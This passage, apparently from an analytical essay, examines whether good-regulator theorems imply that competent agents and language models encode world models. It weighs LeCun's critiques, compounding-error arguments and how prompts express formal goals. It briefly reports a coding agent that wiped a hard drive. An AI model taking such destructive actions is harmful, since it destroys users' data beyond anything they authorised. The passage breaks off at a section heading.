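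Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) also cite Conant and Ashby in an experimental study of language models, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, for the idea that optimal interaction with an environment leads a system to encode a model of it. They define world models as representations of an environment's dynamics that enable an agent to simulate and predict, but they look for a representation of where objects are. They gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that simple probes could recover the spatial relations from its activations almost perfectly. They report that altering those activations shifted the model's output accordingly. This is evidence for a state representation, and its strength does not depend on the theorem.

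Their argument also treats text prediction as a kind of regulation. During ordinary pre-training, a language model's guess about the next token has no effect on what that token is, so there is nothing for the model to control. One can fit prediction into the theorem's form by treating the next token as the state, the prediction as the action and the score as the outcome. But Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator responds to the true state, and a language model has to predict the next token without seeing it.

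Wentworth gives a version for regulators with imperfect information, in which the best action depends only on the posterior over the state. For next-token prediction, that posterior is the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which a language model is trained to output. So the theorem shows only that an ideal predictor's output depends on the ideal prediction, not whether the predictor also has a model of doors or cups. The term "regulator" fits a language model better when it runs in a scaffold, where its commands change what happens next.

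Other arguments apply Wentworth's version to real networks but drop the optimality condition. One commenter on his post thought it came close to proving that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". In a more cautious sketch of how this would work, the commenter said that training gradually leads a network to store whatever information has affected its performance so far. Wentworth called the sketch basically correct, but warned that applying the theorem to a particular network would require care in deciding which parts count as the system, the regulator and the stored summary.

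*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on an online forum, makes those choices by treating the training data as X, the network's parameters as M, and the situation the network faces in use as Y. If the network is trained to drive a car, its parameters should retain information about heavy clouds, which affect driving, and discard information about aeroplanes. This is a sensible way to apply the theorem, but it yields the full posterior only for a network that performs optimally and stores nothing superfluous. Training alone guarantees neither, because it improves the network's predictions only until the developers stop, and the usual objective does not directly penalise storing information.

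The essay also argues, partly on other grounds, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will keep their knowledge of the world in a single, separate module. Wentworth's theorem does not support this claim, because any one-to-one encoding of the posterior satisfies the theorem, including one spread across the whole network. The essay mentions contrary evidence from ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model answered accordingly when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. This counts against a single store of facts, but not against the theorem, which concerns only the amount of information.

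### How much of the slogan survives

A defender of the slogan can reply that its original proof was bad but that there are now better ones. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator and requires neither minimal entropy nor simplicity. The regulator only has to be able to keep itself and its environment within some set of good states indefinitely, from a suitable starting point. An observer can then always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the regulator receives sensory input.

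Virgo and colleagues say that the model in this version may be trivial, which is how they account for the many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. The robot that always pulls needs only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Someone who denies that language models understand the world could accept that they have models in this sense, because a thermostat has one too. The proof also covers only deterministic systems, and they say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward, which matters for language models that choose their words by sampling.

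*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) offers another repair, also for deterministic systems. It replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce the system's output. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem differently, proving a version for entropy-minimising regulators with imperfect knowledge, a case that Wentworth had left open.

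Wentworth's theorem is the most useful of these for the argument about language models, because it requires the stored information to be more than trivial. Its condition on tasks is plausible for them, since users can later ask about almost anything. The condition on memory is harder to meet. While processing a conversation, a language model can usually refer back to the earlier text, so it does not need to condense that text into a posterior. But it normally has to answer questions about its training data from its weights, which cannot hold all of that data. The corrected slogan would be that a network that predicted text optimally, and stored no more than it needed, would have to encode a posterior over every feature of the world that affected the text.

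That is a reason to expect training to push networks towards storing facts about the world, but it does not prove that any existing network has stored a particular fact, because Wentworth's theorem has no equivalent of a regret bound. In the car park example, suppose the robot treats bicycle mornings like mornings with no vehicle and tries the door. It loses no time by this mistake when the detour takes 10 minutes, but it loses an average of 1.25 minutes on each bicycle morning when the detour takes 2.5 minutes. A nearly optimal robot can therefore keep no record of the bicycle, and the theorem does not show how much else it could leave out.

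Li and colleagues find Conant and Ashby's theorem inspiring in spirit, but say it does not seem immediately useful for neural networks because it relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Wentworth's version removes some of those premises, including perfect knowledge of the state, but still requires optimal performance.

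## The case that next-token predictors lack a world model

The theorems show what a system must contain, given what it can do. LeCun, the most prominent critic of language models, argues instead from their training data and the way they produce output. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). Gamble, whose firm has invested in LeCun's company, quotes him in *AI for the Real World* calling them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is stronger than his remark in April that "almost none" of today's agents can do so.

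### Text and the physical world

LeCun's argument about data compares a language model's training text with what a young child sees, using figures from his slides for the April lecture. A typical language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, have delivered 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

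The two totals are almost equal, so quantity cannot explain why the child knows things about cups and doors that a language model does not, and the argument has to be about the kind of data. According to The Next Web, LeCun thinks video is redundant but dense with information about how the world works, and that children learn gravity and motion from it without anyone labelling what they see. The calculation does not show how much of that data a child needs. Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that when LeCun made the same comparison in early 2025, he added that blind children receive their data through touch, but his figures cover only the optic nerve.

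The necessity theorems apply wherever an agent's knowledge comes from. An agent that is competent at opening doors must encode how the latch is likely to respond, whether it learned this from video or from novels. If LeCun is right about text, we have reason to expect models trained on text not to become competent at physical tasks.

### Predicting words and predicting consequences

LeCun's definition of a world model is close to the one in the theorems. He defines it as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, given an observation of that system. He adds that the prediction should take place in an abstract representation, and in his slides he excludes video generators and digital twins.

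The slides describe one kind of agent that maps the current state straight to an action, and another that predicts the results of several candidate actions and searches for one that accomplishes the task. LeCun says that language-model agents are the first kind and so have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". But a direct mapping is a policy, and a good enough policy already contains the probabilities that Richens and colleagues extract. So even if LeCun is right that such an agent never imagines results, it could still contain the information needed to predict them.

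In a September 2026 keynote, which appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that a network does no reasoning while it produces a single token. Developers compensate with chain of thought, in which the model writes many more tokens than the answer needs. He told Gamble that this is a very inefficient way to approach reasoning, which he thinks of as a search through a model of the world.

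An obvious objection is that a language model can describe the consequences of an action when asked. In a summary of another interview, 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun answers that such descriptions reproduce patterns of language from the training data, and that a model writing a plan selects the text that sounds more like a good plan. But a model whose descriptions are accurate for situations unlike those in its training data is a predictor in the theorems' sense, whatever mechanism produces them. LeCun has a good case if the descriptions are accurate only for familiar situations, and only experiments can show whether their accuracy extends further.

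The same summary reports that many language models, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, recommend walking because it is so close, although the car has to get there too. The models fail to predict the state that results from walking, in which the car is still at home. Such failures matter because the theorem's bound has to hold for every goal that the proof uses. A model that makes this mistake may still correctly predict what a software command will do.

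LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where, he told Gamble, reasoning is essentially symbol manipulation. Yet in Seoul in October 2026 he said that any system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile. An agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is acting in a digital world, where the files are the state and the commands are the actions. If it does this well, LeCun's rule implies that it can predict what its commands do.

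He can avoid this conclusion by denying that it does this well enough. 鉅亨網 reports that he cites a coding agent that wiped a hard drive, and that he considers programming the area where language models are most reliable because people can check the code afterwards. On that view, the question about coding agents is how well they perform when nobody is checking.

### What LeCun would build instead

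LeCun accepts that next-token prediction works for text, where the vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. In a debate with Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, he said that video has effectively infinite possible next frames and that nobody can represent a distribution over them.

One of LeCun's examples is a pen standing upright on someone's palm. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. Suppose it falls to the left half the time and to the right the other half. A network trained to minimize squared error on the next frame does best by averaging the two outcomes, which produces a faint pen on each side. LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing with methods that predict video pixels.

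His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor takes the numbers for the current observation, together with an action, and predicts the numbers for the next observation rather than the frame itself. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the encoder's output for the next observation. The encoder can therefore leave out the direction in which the pen falls and keep the fact that it falls.

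Training has to prevent the encoder from returning the same numbers for every scene, which would make prediction easy but useless, like the robot that satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem by always pulling. LeCun's slides list several methods that force the encoder to retain information. Once trained, the agent plans by running candidate sequences of actions through the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

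Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed between 65% and 80% of tasks that required a robot to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, although the trials took place in controlled laboratories. This is good evidence that a system can plan with a predictor trained mostly on video, but it is not evidence about what language models fail to learn from text.

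### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's other well-known argument dates from 2023. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to a post in which he called autoregressive language models "exponentially diverging and doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a text of n tokens contains no error is

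(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The argument does not appear in the text of LeCun's April 2026 slides, but other researchers still develop it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism by which one error leads the model to base every later token on corrupted text.

Critics of the formula usually object to its assumption that errors are independent. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies the formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, defends the assumption as generous, arguing that if one error makes the next more likely, the true success rate can only be lower. That is wrong if e is the average error rate. If each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when errors are independent but 90% of the time when errors always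 occur together, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer attempts.

The more serious problem is that the formula gives the chance that every token is right. This equals the chance of a right answer only if a single wrong token is fatal. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which other papers cite as a formal proof of the compounding argument, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that at each step correct working goes wrong with probability ε, and wrong working comes right again with probability c. If sₙ is the chance that the working is correct after n steps, then

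sₙ₊₁ = (1 − ε)sₙ + c(1 − sₙ).

As n grows, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε), which is zero only if c is zero. *Faith and Fate* states this as an upper limit, with c as the highest possible chance of recovery. With ε = 0.01, the chance of being right is as follows.

| Chance of recovery at each step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

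In *Faith and Fate*, models recover from errors by accident. Reasoning models can recover deliberately by rereading their working, writing that a step was mistaken and trying another. An arithmetic experiment suggests how they might detect a mistake. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and confidently after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, although the last digit does not depend on the others. This partly supports LeCun, because earlier errors made later predictions worse. It also means that the models' internal states differed between correct and incorrect working, and a model would need such a difference to notice its own mistakes.

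Some papers argue that the problem is worse than the formula implies. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), errors that remain in the text raise the failure rate at every later step. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by 5% a step, it reaches 11% by step 50. The paper describes this as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) concludes that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, but its derivation assumes an exponential form for the error rate.

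Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens are not equally risky. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and they expect the serious errors to occur in those tokens. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are risky, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are safe, the chance of a text with no errors is 40%. But if the share stays at 9%, that chance still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay only by assuming that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they say nobody has yet measured on a single benchmark.

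Taking the most common answer from many attempts improves accuracy, by 17.9 points on one set of school mathematics problems. The formula can explain this, although they think it cannot. If 37% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common.

Software agents are better evidence against the argument. They now work for hours at a time despite making many mistakes. When a command fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text and the model tries something else. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. For the formula to fit, the rate of fatal errors would have to be about 1 in 144,000 tokens. A defender of the argument can choose an e that small, but then the formula no longer predicts failure at the lengths LeCun had in mind.

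Recovery does depend on the environment. According to 鉅亨網, LeCun argues that a chatbot's user can try again after a bad answer, but many of a robot's mistakes are irreversible. Richens and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the robot can permanently break the door, c is zero for that mistake, and their proof does not apply as it stands.

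LeCun's own planners face a version of the same problem. In his slides, the world model runs "auto-regressively", so each prediction becomes the input to the next. If 1% of those predictions went fatally wrong, a chain of 1,000 would fail as often as a chain of 1,000 tokens with the same error rate. He proposes a hierarchy in which upper levels make fewer, coarser predictions over longer periods. Ten such predictions, each with a 1% chance of error, would all be right about 90% of the time. A language model that writes an outline before filling in the details may benefit similarly.

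Even if errors did compound as LeCun described, an agent might still have to encode a world model. Suppose an agent is optimal except for a fatal slip on 1% of sub-goals. Its failure rate on goals of depth n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. In Richens and colleagues' formula, the error bound for an outcome with probability 0.5 is tightest near depth 100, at about 0.12. At depth 1,000 it exceeds 3, too large to constrain a probability. This is only an illustration, because random slips make an agent stochastic and the original theorem covers deterministic agents. But it suggests that an agent that usually fails within a few hundred steps could still have to encode the probability of a single action's outcome fairly accurately.

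### Other critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for over a decade that statistical predictors imitate the patterns of language without really understanding causality or logic. According to The Decoder, he differs from LeCun mainly in the remedy he proposes. LeCun wants new ways of learning, while Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. Marcus's criticism also seems broader, because it includes logic, which belongs to the domain of symbols where LeCun thinks language models do well.

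Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts both current systems and the novelty of LeCun's proposal. He told Brodsky in 2025 that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that planning with a single-level model is hopeless, like planning a holiday as 800 million muscle activations. He also said he had seen nothing in deep learning resembling the formation of concepts that took people from retinal images to the equations of electromagnetism. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, thought that AI systems could develop their own world models but that nobody yet knew how to build them.

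Some journalism goes further than these researchers do. A Quartz article about LeCun describes language models as pattern-matching machines with "no internal representation of how reality works", which would rule out even a state representation. The article's example is a coffee cup that suddenly changes colour or vanishes, but this is a failure of video generators and is not evidence about language models.

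Defenders reply that a simple training objective can produce a complicated system. Brown compares next-token training to evolution, which produced complex organisms by a simple rule, and points to models that solve Olympiad mathematics problems absent from their training data. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that although engineers use next-token prediction to create these models, it does not follow that the models' abilities amount to nothing more. This reply rebuts one argument against a world model, but it does not show that the models have one.

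### The reply that a language model already is a world model

In *From Tokens to States*, Paul Dubois makes the bolder claim that language models are already a special kind of world model, because the text so far can serve as the state and the next token as the action. If he is right, LeCun is mistaken to treat language models and world models as separate categories.

The formal part of this reply is correct but proves very little. A program that prints random letters fits the same scheme, since its state is the string so far and each action adds a letter. Dubois himself calls the language model a "degenerate" case of a world model.

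His direct answer to LeCun is more substantial. He argues that tokens are only the interface and that the model represents the world in its internal activations. His main example is a small network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations encode the board position with over 99% accuracy. This is evidence that a network can represent the state of a simple, fully specified world, but the claim that language models predict what actions do in larger environments needs further evidence.

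Dubois also concedes that, unlike a general world model, a language model has a state made only of discrete tokens, and that it recomputes that state from the text at every pass instead of storing it. He adds that it learns from raw text, not from records of a state, an action and the next state. He agrees with LeCun that planning with predictions in an abstract space, and adjusting the plan as results come in, is "beyond current LLMs".

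They still disagree about how to get there. Dubois describes a gradual path from predicting the next token, through predicting several tokens or a summary of the text to come, to predicting the model's own next internal state, and finally to JEPA. Every stage except JEPA can use text from the internet. JEPA needs records of actions and their results, and he estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text, so the gradual path eventually faces the same data shortage as a fresh start.

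### Which arguments contradict the theorems

To refute a theorem that competence requires a predictor, a critic would need a system that meets the competence condition without a predictor, and none of these critics offers one. Instead, they deny that the systems are competent, using the arguments from text and from compounding errors and LeCun's frequent observation that no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can. These claims are consistent with the theorem, which lends some support to LeCun's statement to Gamble that only a system able to predict the consequences of its actions can be a reliable agent. LeCun goes beyond the theorem in requiring the agent to make its predictions before it acts.

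Criticism of how language models plan does not conflict with the theorem either, since the theorem does not require an agent to plan. Marcus's complaint about causality only partly conflicts with it, because an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still be unable to answer counterfactual questions.

The conflict arises when a critic says that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions at all but accepts that they perform well on a wide range of tasks in some environment. LeCun comes closest to this position when he discusses programming. To keep both claims, he would have to show that success at programming does not meet the theorem's conditions, for example because the agents fail completely at some of the goals used in the proof or depend on people to catch their mistakes.

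## The view that the theorems are sound but settle little about language models

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent enough, its choices determine a model of its environment. They do not prove that any given language model is that competent. LeCun and a defender of language models can therefore both accept the proof and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

### One theorem, two arguments

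The argument that a language model has a world model goes like this:

1. If an agent's failure rate stays within a bound on the goals that the proof uses, its choices determine an accurate model of its environment.
2. This language model's failure rate, in this environment, stays within the bound.
3. Therefore its choices determine an accurate model of this environment.

The critic's argument starts from the same theorem:

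1. If an agent's failure rate stays within a bound on the goals that the proof uses, its choices determine an accurate model of its environment.
2. This language model's choices do not determine an accurate model of this environment.
3. Therefore its failure rate exceeds the bound on at least one of those goals.

Both arguments are valid, and Richens and colleagues use both. They use the second when they predict limits on AI in domains that nobody can model.

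The critic's argument is strong when the agent's world model is badly wrong. Suppose a software agent uses a command that works half the time, and the extraction algorithm, run with 25 attempts, estimates the success rate at 0.7. For the algorithm to return that estimate, the agent must have bet on "more than 17 successes", which had a 2% chance, instead of "at most 17", which had a 98% chance. Its failure rate on that goal was therefore about 0.98. But the agent might still do well at everything its users ask for, since users rarely set bets of this kind.

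The theorem can't settle which of the two arguments is right, because they differ on the agent's competence, which the theorem assumes. Researchers would need to measure either the agent's competence or its world model without assuming the other.

People on both sides also tend to change the meaning of "model" partway through their arguments. Critics who claim that language models never simulate the results of their actions cannot infer from this that the models are incompetent. They would have to show that nobody could recover the probabilities of those results from a model's choices, even by asking unlimited questions. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they conclude from recoverable probabilities that a system plans or understands.

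### What it means for a policy to determine a model

According to the theorem, the policy "fully determines a model" of the transition probabilities, meaning that a fixed procedure turns the policy into estimates that are close to the truth for every agent that meets the bound. One policy therefore cannot be highly competent in two very different environments. A robot that bets optimally on the stiff latch, which opens 35% of the time, will choose "at most 10 openings in 20 pushes". If someone replaces the latch with one that opens 70% of the time, that bet has a 5% chance of success.

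To determine something is not the same as having it written down. The lengths of a triangle's sides determine its angles, but a list of three lengths does not include any angles. There are three different claims one could make about the robot and the 0.35:

- The probability is recoverable if an outsider can work it out from the robot's choices.
- The robot contains it, in a stricter sense, if some part of the robot represents it in a form that a simple probe could read.
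- The robot uses it if changing that part would change what the robot does.

The theorem proves only that the probability can be recovered. A network can also contain a world model without using it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts. One part holds a model of the world, but the output depends only on the other.

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". But they also say that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the policy is a function of those activations. This claim holds for the network's responses to all the goals taken together. When the network faces a single bet, its activations need only determine whether it pushes or pulls. Researchers who probed the network during that decision might find no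 trace of 0.35, even though they could recover it from the answers to many bets.

The 2025 conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, and the later version replaces "need" with "contain". "Need" suggests that the agent uses the model, which the proof does not show. "Contain" is closer to the result, although it may still suggest a separate component. Elsewhere the paper says that general agents "are" world models, which fits the mathematics better, since the information is in the policy as a whole. Zhu claims more modestly that generalist agents "may benefit" from learning predictive world models, which could be true even if no theorem applied to those agents.

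The paper's experiments used agents that each learned an explicit model of the environment from a random walk and then planned with it. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiments show that extraction works when an agent has a model. None of the agents was built without a model, so the experiments don't establish that an agent contains a model whenever one can be recovered from its choices.

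The results also suggest that the algorithm recovers the agent's own model of the environment, including its errors. For agents that had learned from 500 steps, the average error was 0.157 with goals of depth 50 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600, so deeper goals barely helped. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error at depth 600 was 0.031. Most of the remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals could not correct.

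### The lookup-table objection

If a list of correct choices is enough, the theorem may make it too easy to have a world model. Suppose the robot carries a printed card with 21 bets about the stiff latch, from "at most 0 openings in 20 pushes, or more than 0" to "at most 20, or more than 20". The card gives the best first move for each bet, which is "pull" for the first seven and "push" for the other fourteen. After that, the robot tosses a coin to choose between pushing and pulling until it has pushed the shut door 20 times.

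The coin-tossing doesn't hurt the robot's performance. Cifuentes proved that on goals like these, which have no deadline, an agent that chooses the right first move and then moves at random does as well as any agent can. So the robot is optimal on all 21 bets, and the extraction algorithm returns 0.325 for the latch. But the card has no probability on it, and if someone asks the robot to get the door open within three pushes or else take a detour, it has no basis for choosing between them.

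Li and colleagues would not call this a model. They think the important question in such disputes is often whether a system will perform well beyond the situations people tested, and the card will not. The card does not strictly break their condition that a model be emergent, because that condition applies to one output at a time and one bet reveals only an inequality. But the theorem's goals force the agent to reveal the odds, one inequality at a time.

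A critic could go further and say that the model is in the extraction procedure. Besides the list of states, the procedure supplies the meaning of each bet and the rule for turning a switching point into a probability. Li and colleagues allow only simple functions between a network and its supposed model, because a complicated function might compute the model itself.

But the extraction algorithm is the same for every agent and every environment. If the robot carries the card for the 70% latch, the same algorithm returns 0.675, so the difference between the two estimates must come from the cards. Getting from card to estimate is also simple, since it takes only the switching point and a line of arithmetic. The best answer is that a predictor needs both the card, which holds the information about this particular latch, and the procedure for turning that information into a prediction.

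Some cards of correct choices do not hold this information. A card that covers only immediate goals, for example, lists "push" for "the door is open at the next step" whether the latch opens 70% of the time or 1% of the time. Richens and colleagues generalise this in a separate proof about agents that are good only at immediate results. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is equally good and any pattern of choices is consistent with any probability.

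### Could anyone learn the card without the odds?

The defender replies that nobody could produce the card without the information on it, because the right move on each row depends on the latch. A robot that learned the card by trial and error would never have to calculate 0.35, but it would have to try both moves on each row and keep the better one. In the row for 6 openings, the two moves succeed 41.7% and 58.3% of the time, so the robot would need about 70 tries of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Each try involves 20 pushes, so the robot would push the shut door about 2,800 times for that row alone. Anyone who counted the openings during those pushes would know the latch's odds to within about two percentage points.

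This reply shows that the information must come from somewhere and that training on these bets is one way to acquire it, but not that the robot stores the information in a form it can use for anything else. The robot might also have got the card from a locksmith who knew the latch, without ever touching a door. That possibility is relevant to language models because they learn largely from what people have written.

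A better reply is that a broadly competent agent could not fit its answers on a card. By Cifuentes's formula, even a door with only two states and two actions has around 10⁷⁷ possible goals of depth 2. An agent that was competent at all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and the door's few transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to have a compact, reusable model, but it relies on an argument about storage that is not part of the theorem. That argument also doesn't apply where the theorem is easiest to satisfy, because the proof uses only a small set of bets, and those do fit on a card.

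### Why the theorem is more than a way of describing behaviour

Some sceptics may suspect that the theorem merely redescribes an agent's behaviour in terms of beliefs, as the well-known representation theorems do. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs. Those beliefs are a world model of a sort, and they fit the person's choices exactly.

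The beliefs assigned to an agent to explain its behaviour need not fit the world. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses its actions at random. One may be able to assign it beliefs and preferences that make its behaviour look optimal. If it values all outcomes equally, for instance, then every choice is as good as any other, whatever it believes about latches. But it did not have to learn about latches to act at random.

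The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is competent. How often an agent succeeds depends on the actual latch as well as on the agent, so a bound on its failures connects its choices to the latch's true odds. Savage's axioms concern only how the agent's preferences relate to one another. Richens and colleagues also say that most current systems do not satisfy such axioms, which is another reason to prefer an assumption about performance.

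To apply the 2025 theorem to a language model, researchers would have to measure how often the model succeeds in the environment itself. If its choices among gambles were consistent enough, they could assign it a probability for each outcome, but they would learn only what the model acts as if it believes, and those beliefs might just be common errors in its training text.

### What a defender has to add

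To apply the theorem to a language model, a defender needs all of the following:

- **Environment:** there is a finite list of states and actions, and the effects of the actions do not change over time.
- **Reversibility:** no mistake is permanent, so the agent can always get from any state to any other.
- **Time:** the agent has no deadline, since Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.
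- **Goal:** the model treats the prompt as its goal and pursues what the prompt describes.
- **Competence:** the failure rate is below 1 by a known margin on every goal the proof uses, including the either-or bets.
- **Randomness:** if the model samples its actions, its failure rate is below one half.
- **Observation:** if the model cannot see the true state, its competence covers goals about the true state, and not only goals about what it sees.
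- **Boundary:** the system credited with the model is the same system that achieved the success, whether that is the language model alone or the model with its scaffold.
- **Version:** the claim is about the model that researchers tested, and does not carry over from a reinforcement-trained model to its base model.

The condition about observation is easy to overlook. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of an environment where every state looks the same. An agent there could be optimal at every goal about appearances without knowing anything about what its actions do.

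All these conditions have to hold for the same system in the same environment. Researchers could make a language model deterministic by always taking its most probable next token, but they could not then rely on success rates measured with random sampling, because the two settings produce different policies.

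## Whether a prompt makes a language model a goal-conditioned agent

The theorems' policy, π(a|h, ψ), takes a history h and a goal ψ as separate inputs, whereas a language model receives both in a single text. If the user's request does not function as ψ, the model is not the kind of agent the theorems describe, however capable it is.

### The case for treating a prompt as a goal

Richens and colleagues write that their class of goals includes "instruction following", which is what people usually want from an AI agent. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a series of actions, each with a required result, and finding the engineer means eventually reaching a certain state. A user could give a language-model agent the same goal in a one-sentence prompt.

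After training, the model's weights stay the same between requests, so a given text should always lead to the same probabilities for the next command. The scaffold has to stay the same too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold, which constructs the prompt. If the harness changes its instructions between two questions, the experimenter is questioning two different policies.

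Suppose a template T turns each formal goal into a request in English. The model and the template together form a goal-conditioned policy:

π_T(a|h, ψ) = the chance that the model issues command a after reading T(ψ) and h.

The definition has no further conditions, so a model can satisfy it without wanting anything. Each template for writing the goals gives the model its own goal-conditioned policy, and the theorem applies to each policy separately. If the model's failure rate stays within the bound under one template, its choices under that template determine the transition probabilities, even if it does badly under all the others.

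Some developers already assume that the theorem applies to language agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of software environment, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents must have world models. But the theorem gives a result only for a template under which the model is competent, and the objections are about whether such a template exists.

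### Writing a formal goal as a prompt

Suppose a language model uses two buttons to control a door. If the door is shut, button A opens it 30% of the time, so P(open|shut, A) = 0.3. Button B shuts the door if it is open. Each kind of sub-goal in the theorems can be expressed in English.

| Formal sub-goal | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Now: the action is B | "Press B first." |
| Eventually: the door is shut and the action is A | "Then press A while the door is shut." |
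| Next: the door is not open | "The door must stay shut." |

Some natural wordings change the goal. Cifuentes defines "eventually" by the first time the condition holds, so every press of A on the shut door counts and the agent cannot discard a bad one. But a model might read "get the door to open twice running" as permission to keep trying until it happens. On that reading, it is certain to succeed both at this goal and at "have the door stay shut three times running". It could then start with either button and have no regret on the goal as it understood it, so its choice would give no information about the latch. A safer wording is that the next two presses of A on the shut door must both open it.

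*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of ambiguity on agents that operate a computer. The researchers rewrote task descriptions to include the success criteria from the evaluation script, without making the tasks trivial. Agents then succeeded more consistently when they repeated the same task, although the gain was smaller for one model, Kimi. So some of an agent's apparent failures occur because the prompt doesn't state the goal clearly.

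### A goal with two alternatives

Theorem 4 in Cifuentes's paper uses goals with two alternatives: press A first and get the outcome r times in a row, or press B first and then fail to get it s times in a row. The best possible chance of success is Pʳ for the first plan and (1 − P)ˢ for the second. When r = 1, the first plan succeeds if the door opens on the first press of A.

| s | Door opens on the first press | Door stays shut s times | Best first move |
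|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | B |
| 2 | 30% | 49% | B |
| 3 | 30% | 34.3% | B |
| 4 | 30% | 24.0% | A |

An optimal model presses B when s = 3 and A when s = 4. An experimenter who knows nothing about the latch can use these choices to bound P. Pressing B at s = 3 implies that (1 − P)³ ≥ P, so P is at most about 0.318. Pressing A at s = 4 implies that P ≥ (1 − P)⁴, so P is at least about 0.276.

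Longer runs narrow the range. An optimal model chooses two openings over seven misses, so P is above about 0.295, and it chooses ten misses over three openings, so P is below about 0.302. In effect, the experimenter measures how many misses in a row are as unlikely as one opening. For P = 0.3 that number is log 0.3 / log 0.7, or about 3.4, and no other value of P gives the same number. The proof follows this pattern. It uses r = s = 1 to find out whether P is below one half, then compares one success with n misses to test for very small values, and then varies r with s fixed at n.

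The model does not have to be perfect. Pressing A at s = 3 would mean a failure rate of at least 0.125, and pressing B at s = 4 a failure rate of at least 0.2, so a deterministic model whose failure rate never exceeds 0.1 must make the same choices as an optimal one. An experimenter who knows only that the failure rate is at most 0.1 can place P between about 0.264 and 0.332. The theorem covers deterministic policies with a failure rate below one half, so the scaffold would have to issue the model's most probable command rather than sampling one.

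### Stating the odds and acting on them

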